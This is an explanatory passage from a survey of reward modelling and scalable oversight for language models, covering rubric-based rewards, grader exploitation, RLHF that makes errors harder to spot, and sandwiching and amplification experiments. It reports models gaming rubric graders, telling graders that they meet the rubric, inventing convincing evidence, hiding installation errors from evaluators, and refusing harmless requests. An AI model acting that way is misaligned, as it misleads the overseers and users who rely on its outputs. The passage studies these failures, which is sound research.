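The first test of FPO was a small simulation with known true values. Standard training approached the best policy and then drifted away from it, while FPO with access to the true values reached it and stayed there. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. A larger reward model made standard training work much better, so developers may be able to avoid much of the problem without FPO.

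They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest score. Another Llama model was used in place of the human evaluators. A separate model compared how the trained policies answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Comparison with standard iterative RLHF | FPO wins | FPO losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
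|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the simulated evaluator's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO estimating the error from the last update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The higher figure is weak evidence for the theory. Subtracting a share of the error r − U from the score is the same as replacing part of the learned reward with the true one, so this version should do better even if foresight has no value. The version without access to the true reward is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The table compares FPO with standard training but not with the original model, so it doesn't establish that standard training collapsed.

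The correction also assumes that the policy cannot influence its evaluators. If their labels are accurate, the policy can raise its future scores only by producing outputs that deserve better scores. But if it can influence evaluators, as the chatbots in the simulated-user experiments did, planning for the next reward model would give it a further incentive to do so.

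## Written rules and rubrics as the objective

A comparison records which answer an evaluator preferred but not why, so when the objective changes, developers can't easily tell which old comparisons are still valid. They can instead write the objective down as a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight for each. A language model, called the grader, checks every output against the rubric, and the weighted verdicts add up to the reward. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF, usually with GRPO.

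### Scoring a medical answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of questions for *Rubrics as Rewards*. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

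The table uses five items from the question's rubric, slightly reworded. Answer A applies the formula, shows the working and tells the doctors to give all 780 mEq, with no warning. Answer B just says to give 150 mEq over four hours.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes |
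| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | no | no |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | yes | no |
| Recommends the full 780 mEq without mentioning the risk | −1 | yes | no |
| **Points** | | **7** | **5** |

Writing c_j = 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, a common formula for the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

The positive weights sum to 17, so A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.29. Training on these two answers would make the dangerous one more likely. The penalty has to exceed 3 points before B comes out ahead. (Some versions divide by a different total or award points for each fault avoided. GRPO's normalisation removes these differences, because they only shift or rescale all the scores for a prompt.)

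### From Sparrow's rules to rule-based rewards

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) was an early system with written rules. People annotated more than 14,000 conversations, and a reward model that took a rule as input learned to detect when an answer broke it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced many of the human labellers with a model that compared answers according to written principles. The model's choices became training data for a reward model. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

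Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. Their method, developed at OpenAI, breaks a policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". The grader estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true, and training maximises

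$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons. Nobody sets the weights by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of known quality, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one that supplied the forbidden content. Mu and colleagues then chose weights that put the total reward of each better answer at least one point above that of each worse one, as far as possible. The method needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader they tried classified 94% of the statements correctly, and the next largest 75%.

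Researchers on the team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, compared three policies.

| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the policy trained with rules avoided forbidden content 96% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the policy trained on human comparisons and 69% for the third policy. The policy trained with rules was therefore slightly less safe than the one trained on human comparisons, but it made far fewer needless refusals.

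### A rubric for every prompt

OpenAI's rules apply to whole classes of requests, whereas Gunjal and colleagues use a separate rubric for each prompt. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models, used reference answers to write the rubrics, which average 7.5 items each.

They tried two ways of scoring. In item-by-item scoring, the grader gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula like the one above combines them. In overall scoring, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. An overall grader could mark answer A down heavily for the dangerous dose, whatever the weights, but a developer can't check how it arrived at the rating. Overall scoring gave the best results. It beat training on a 1-to-10 rating given without any rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice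 test of graduate-level science. (Both figures are relative improvements.)

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, combines the views of many experts into one score. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues count 48,000 clinician-written criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. The physicians don't need to agree on a general definition of good advice. One can write criteria that reward thoroughness in one conversation, another can penalise needless alarm in a different one, and both affect the average. But an average can hide dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third lower than their average.

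To find out where the improvement came from, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
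| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer, with no rubric, produced about two thirds of the total improvement. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" this method, but a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support that claim. Rubrics do seem to add to the improvement when their writer has a reference answer.

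HealthBench also favours the method somewhat, because it too scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem, and the improvement there was smaller.

A rubric with a single item that a program can check is a verifiable reward, so rubrics and verifiable rewards are easy to combine in training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

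### Editing the objective

Suppose new medical guidance lowers the recommended first dose from 150 mEq to 100 mEq. The developer changes one number in the rubric, and the grader applies the new standard to the next answer it reads. If the objective came from comparisons instead, the developer would have to find every pair in which the dose influenced the choice and ask evaluators to judge it again. The policy needs further training either way.

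Mu and colleagues describe how slow the second route can be. Some of their annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere, and fixing such problems often means relabelling data. The first policy trained on human safety comparisons also refused every harmless request in the test set. The instructions hadn't specified how often annotators should include a bad refusal among the answers to harmless prompts, so the reward model saw too few examples of refusals ranked low. The team discovered this only after training the policy, and had to change the data and train again.

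In another test, the objective had changed since the safety comparisons were collected, and a policy trained on them refused too often. Adding rule-based rewards to the old reward model made the policy safer and cut needless refusals by 10%.

A written criterion also keeps its full weight until someone edits it, whereas discounting comparisons by age weakens old rules that still apply.

### Rubrics that change during training

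Someone writing a rubric in advance cannot anticipate everything a policy will learn to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. Answers earn points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an irrelevant remark about what happens in acid.

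Their method writes new criteria while training is under way:

1. For each prompt, sample eight answers from the current policy and eight from a comparison policy, either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Show a language model the answers in pairs, along with the existing rubric, and ask it to turn any important differences that the rubric misses into new weighted criteria.
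3. Remove duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria, and add them to the rubric.
4. Grade the answers on the longer rubric and update the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. If g is the policy update under the true objective and ĝ the update under the rubric, then

$$\|g-\hat g\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{missing}}|w_j|.$$

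Each missing criterion increases the possible error by that criterion's weight. The bound assumes that everything already in the rubric is correct and correctly weighted, so it does not cover errors introduced by adding a wrong criterion.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, with and without a correction for the length of its answers.

| Reward | Win rate | Corrected for length |
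|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall rating without a rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus new criteria (previous policy) | 55.0% | 30.4% |
| The same, plus new criteria (original model) | 54.0% | 31.5% |

The fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but correcting for length removed the entire gain. With the new criteria, a gain of 2 to 3 points remained after the correction. Some of these criteria discouraged padding, for example by asking that an answer avoid "over-enumeration".

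Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a related method to train *DR Tulu*, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. For each prompt, a language model first writes permanent criteria from search results. At every training step, it reads the policy's latest reports and adds criteria that reward useful facts the policy has found and penalize faults the reports share, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. To limit the grading work, training keeps only the added criteria on which the reports' scores vary most.

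The model averaged 53.9 across four benchmarks after learning from GPT-5's examples and 65.6 after reinforcement learning, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. The evolving criteria explain only a small part of the improvement. In a shorter experiment, leaving them out lowered the score by at most 2 points, though the gap was still widening. The method scored only 1.3 points lower when the small model that training started from both wrote the rubrics and did the grading.

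The rule for keeping criteria may allow copying to return. Once every report avoids copying, scores on that criterion no longer vary, so training drops it. Nothing then discourages copying until the rubric writer notices it again.

### Exploiting the grader

The policy learns to satisfy the grader's reading of the rubric, which may differ from what the rubric's writer meant. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak grader and with a strong one. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. Three more capable models from different companies then checked the graders' verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

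With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rise alone doesn't prove exploitation, because ordinary grading errors will account for more of a policy's new credit as it runs out of real improvements to make. The HealthBench results are stronger evidence of exploitation. With the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong grader it was still improving at the end.

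Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In terms of the bicarbonate question, a grader might

- accept a dose without a time limit when the criterion requires both;
- assume that an answer has explained the risk because it seems to imply one;
- accept general advice to be cautious in place of a specific dose.

A policy's answers can also include statements to the grader that they meet the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), such statements became more common during training, even in answers that lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric required. After 600 steps, all eight sampled answers got full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric no longer provided any training signal on those prompts.

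Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. Across the four main runs, the gap tracked the checkers' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked. The training reward kept rising almost to the end in every run, so it could not be used to detect that peak.

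Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the grader known biases so they can see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes making exploitation harder by leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy is rarely graded on the same rubric twice.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

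A better grader cannot enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the model it started from. The checkers preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The checkers are models too and may be biased against long answers, but the number of false claims, counted separately, also rose during training.

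The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy an item about consulting a healthcare provider by adding a stock disclaimer. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, but 76% of their weight still rewards presence, so a model can score higher on HealthBench while giving bloated answers.

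Penalties are an obvious remedy, but they are hard to write in advance. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not its rubrics included items about common mistakes. They suggest that the models writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes the policy would make. This favours writing criteria after seeing the policy's answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubrics before training begins.

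### Choosing the weights

Weights made little difference on average in Gunjal and colleagues' tests. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. The criteria may rarely have conflicted, as in Williams's experiment. When criteria do conflict, as in the bicarbonate example, the weights can decide which answer scores higher. The number of criteria also matters, because a topic split into three criteria can count three times.

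If people can't say how much weight they give each criterion, a developer can infer the weights from their comparisons of answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) starts with every set of weights that sums to one and gives each criterion at least 0.01. Each comparison then rules out the sets that would rank the two answers the other way. If no set is left, a weighted sum of those criteria cannot reproduce the person's choices. The paper tests this on 80 evaluators, with up to eight comparisons each, and concludes that developers still need to check the inferred weights separately against people's preferences.

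There may also be no single set of weights that fits different people's comparisons. Suppose one answer to the bicarbonate question gives only the right dose, and another gives the formula and the working but no dose. A physician who wants to act at once prefers the first, so for her the dose must outweigh the formula and the working together. Her colleague wants to check the reasoning and prefers the second, so for him the dose must weigh less than they do. The rubric above gives 5 points for the dose and 8 for the formula and working, so a policy trained on it would learn to answer as the second physician prefers.

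## When evaluators cannot judge the output

A rubric only helps if whoever applies it can tell whether an output meets its criteria. In a 2017 experiment, Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators gave positive feedback because the video made them think the hand was holding it (Lang and Forré, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, 2025).

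A second camera angle might have exposed this mistake, but more comparisons of the same videos would not have corrected it. Long arguments and complicated programs are harder to check.

### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to spot. It uses two tasks with known correct answers, so people's approval of the outputs can be compared with whether the outputs were correct.

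In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena.

In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average. The researchers didn't have enough human evaluations of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so during training the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest.

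Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each comparison covered 250 questions or problems.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
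|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Greater leniency explains only part of this, because their error rate rose by 15.6 percentage points while their approval rate rose by only 6. If the models' accuracy stayed exactly the same, the evaluators wrongly accepted about 11 more answers per 100 and wrongly rejected about 5 more.

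Lack of effort doesn't explain this. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Most individual evaluators also got worse, including 90% of the programmers.

After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less and used invented evidence that people found more believable. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The corresponding program from before RLHF passed 58% of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

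In a control experiment, the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. In ordinary reward over-optimisation, people may still notice that the outputs have become worse, but here the outputs that exploited the reward also misled people.

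The programming reward nearly guaranteed this result, since the model earned it by passing the kind of simple test that evaluators write. Wen and colleagues defend the reward by noting that its correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). The result with Chatbot Arena votes doesn't have this weakness. In both tasks, though, the evaluators were limited mainly by time. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so the experiment shows what happens when evaluation is rushed, not when no one is able to judge the work.

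Later results with newer models point the same way, although none repeats the experiment. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that RLHF on the newer Llama 3 raised simulated users' satisfaction while making the advice less useful. AI checkers preferred the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained only when the checkers had the rubric. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's safety report on o1, a 2024 reasoning model, as showing that o1 sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important, though that doesn't establish that RLHF was the cause.

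### When evaluators see only part of what happened

AI systems that browse the web or run software do much of their work out of the user's sight. Lang and colleagues model this by separating what happened, a history h, from what the evaluator saw, o(h). The evaluator forms a belief B about which histories could have produced what she saw, and judges by the average value of those histories:

$$V_{\text{obs}}(h)=\sum_{h'}B\big(h'\mid o(h)\big)\,V(h').$$

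Ordinary RLHF learns V_obs, the apparent value, and trains the policy to maximise it.

In one example, an AI assistant has installed a driver, which is worth 1, and can now try to install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages so that a failure does not appear in the log, but the evaluator dislikes this, so hiding a failure subtracts another 1. Suppose the second installation works half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there, for a value of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a value of −5. She therefore estimates the value at −2, the average of the two.

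| Policy | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors. Reporting them looks better to the evaluator only if she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6 when the log shows no errors.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if evaluators overestimate its results more than they would the best policy's, and it therefore looks better to them than the best policy.

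A suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real value to make a better impression. Suppose a different package is worth 5 if its installation succeeds and −1 if it fails, again with even odds. The log normally reports only failures. A detailed log would prove success, but the evaluator finds it annoying, so a success with a detailed log is worth only 4. Installing quietly is truly worth 2 on average, and installing with a detailed log is worth 1.5. If the evaluator thinks silence means success only 10% of the time, she values the quiet policy at −0.25, so RLHF chooses the detailed log. If she thinks silence means success 90% of the time, the assistant scores best by skipping the installation, which she values at 4.5 even though its true value is 0.

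They prove that RLHF can fail only through deceptive inflation or overjustification in this setting. The proof assumes that each history always produces the same observation and that comparisons are unlimited. RLHF then picks the policy that looks best to the evaluator. If the truly best policy looks worse than this one but is worth more, the gap between apparent and true value must be larger for RLHF's policy. This gap equals a policy's average overestimate minus its average underestimate. RLHF's policy must therefore have a higher average overestimate than the truly best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimate, which is overjustification.

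Lang and colleagues tested whether it helps to account for the evaluator's limited view, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, accounting for those beliefs led to the right one in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. Accounting for beliefs did not fix the hidden-error case in the table. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of those two kinds of success. A reward model could fit all her choices while giving a very high score to success with suppression, which would again encourage the assistant to hide errors.

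### Modelling what evaluators believe

Nobody forms a probability distribution over everything an AI system might have done. Lang and Forré suggest modelling beliefs about a limited number of *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let a_f(h) be how strongly feature f is present in what happened, b_f(o) how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and w_f how much she values it. Then

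$$\text{true value}=\sum_f a_f(h)\,w_f,\qquad \text{feedback}=\sum_f b_f(o)\,w_f.$$

Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 1 to a video in which the hand is only in front of the ball. Ordinary training credits the score to what the hand did. If the developer knows that the evaluator believed she saw a grasp, the developer can infer that a grasp is worth 1. Since the video contains no grasp, putting the hand in front of the ball earns nothing.

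This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If she believes a movement is smooth exactly when she believes it ended in a grasp, we can't tell from her feedback which of the two she values. Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered if the linear span of her beliefs across all observations includes every combination of features that can occur.

A developer is unlikely to know an evaluator's exact beliefs, or even which features she thinks in. Lang and Forré show that a broader belief model can be used instead, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the correct one can, and its own features meet the same condition. They propose building one from a large pretrained model, partly because other researchers have found ways to translate such models' internal representations into concepts that people understand. The proposal is theoretical,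 and it depends on the pretrained model representing what happened, including the parts the evaluator missed.

### Feedback before the consequences are known

An evaluator who sees a whole output can also misjudge it because its effects lie in the future. A tenant can rate a chatbot's letter to her landlord as soon as she reads it, but the letter's value depends on whether the landlord pays. Her rating reflects what she expects to happen, so the chatbot can raise it by making her too optimistic.

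Liang and colleagues studied this with a simulated shopping assistant. The chatbot can see the price and features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. If she buys nothing, her utility is 0. If she buys a product that lacks a feature she needs, it is −1. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. A larger language model simulated the customers and chose between the two conversations in each of 10,000 pairs to provide training data.

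With feedback collected right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training, but true utility fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television. None of the three options had that resolution, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did. Liang and colleagues found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

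Their remedy, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), delays the feedback:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature she needs.
3. The evaluator sees the outcome and then compares the conversations.

With this feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions was 8K. In an online study with real users, RLHS also improved the objective value of people's choices and their satisfaction. Outside shopping, RLHS improved the models on tests of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy, whereas ordinary RLHF made them worse than before training.

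Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. The simulator doesn't use what the chatbot said about the products, so false claims can't improve the simulated result. But inaccurate simulations can still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. The shop had a complete table of facts about each product, but to simulate whether a court would accept a tenant's legal argument, a model would need much of the expertise that the evaluator lacks.

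### Testing non-experts against experts

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let evaluators supervise work they could not reliably judge unaided. These methods are hard to test on work that nobody can judge, because nobody can tell whether they succeeded. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than typical non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade only the final result. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a chatbot give sound medical advice without consulting doctors or the medical literature, and doctors would check the advice.

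The researchers can repeat this with better methods until non-experts succeed at the first attempt on many different tasks. Such a method might also work where no experts can check it.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model, a 52-billion-parameter chatbot, but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers took the place of the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, which consists of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other set covered short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that participants couldn't read the whole story.

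| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best prompting method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did clearly better than either did alone. On the exam questions, they learned to ask the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to present each option as a true-or-false question in a new conversation. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could find in the text.

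The evidence is limited, however. Each set of questions had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person did too well unaided to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers wouldn't have those answers. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy. The four participants' combined confidence was at its maximum for 84 of the 100 exam questions, but their answer was wrong on 19% of those.

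Sandwiching also requires experts who are better than the model, so a task stops being suitable once models overtake the experts.

### Knowing when the model is wrong

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, offer a less encouraging explanation of the exam results. Perhaps participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Simple arithmetic suggests that this could account for the whole improvement. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores about 57%, the same as the unaided participants. If she instead accepts the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time, which was the chatbot's accuracy with a plain prompt, her score rises to about 76%. The participants scored 75%. (This assumes that the model does equally well on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't.)

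Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the original data, and their results fit this explanation. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model, but they may have talked longer about harder questions. If they did mostly defer to the model, the benefit would shrink as models improve, because people would know fewer things that the model didn't.

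Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people. The questions were chosen to be hard for non-specialists and covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's answers, recorded beforehand, were right on exactly three of the four. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

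Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 56% to about 70%, still below the model's 75%. When the model's recorded answer was wrong, participants finished with the right answer in only 72 of 192 cases (38%). In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation.

People who expect a model to be right may discount signs that it is wrong because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Yet participants would have scored 75% by accepting every recorded answer, and the study's figures imply that they rejected about 100 right answers while correcting 72 wrong ones. Participants therefore distrusted many right answers as well as trusting wrong ones. Accepting every answer may be good enough for a user, but feedback that only repeats the model's answers can't correct its mistakes.

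Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, and it made the probabilities they gave for their answers less reliable. A £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference either.

In a second experiment, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web, and one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to investigate its claims. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong.

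## Dividing the evaluation into subtasks and among specialists

An evaluator who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge part of it. A tenant who can't tell whether a ten-page legal argument about her deposit would succeed in court can still check the date she moved out, and a lawyer can check whether the cited statute covers her lease. Some methods divide a task into pieces small enough for one person to judge, while others use specialists who each know only one field. Both work only if the separate judgments can be combined into a sound judgment of the whole.

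### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model X on questions that nobody can answer alone. A person H who can consult several copies of X should do better than X does by itself, so X can learn from the team's answers. Four processes run side by side:

1. H takes a question, puts a few subquestions to copies of X, and writes an answer based on theirs.
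2. A second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to choose subquestions and combine answers as H does.
3. H′ and the copies of X answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X learns to give the team's final answers directly, without asking subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. For this to continue, H and X together need to be only a little better than X alone.

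Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic tasks, with a short program in place of H. In one task, X was given a rearrangement σ of 64 items and had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of σ. The program could only halve the problem, for example by using σ³⁷(x) = σ(σ¹⁸(σ¹⁸(x))).

X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program could divide these tasks perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks.

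### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, apply the same idea to evaluation, which brings it closer to RLHF:

1. Train a first model, A₁, with ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge unaided.
2. Have evaluators assess the outputs of a second model, A₂, on a harder task, with A₁ helping them.
3. Fit a reward model to these assisted judgments and train A₂ on its scores.
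4. Use A₂ to help evaluate A₃, and continue in the same way.

One example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would take far too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers to do it directly.

In amplification, H has to build an answer from the parts. Here she only has to assess an answer, so the policy can find solutions that she and her helpers would not have thought of. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, assessing an answer is easier than producing one. They note that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but should hold again if the evaluator also asks for an explanation.

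The division also has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the novel copies its plot from another book, nothing in training discourages copying. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose a division and another could point out what it omits. This helps only if the second model notices the omission. They present all this as a research direction and did not test it.

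### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, combined the two ideas at OpenAI. A fixed program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. A typical book produced a tree like this:

| Level | Input | Longest summary allowed | Summaries per book |
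|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| Second | 10 to 13 summaries from the bottom level | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Third | Up to 8 summaries from the second level | 384 tokens | A few |
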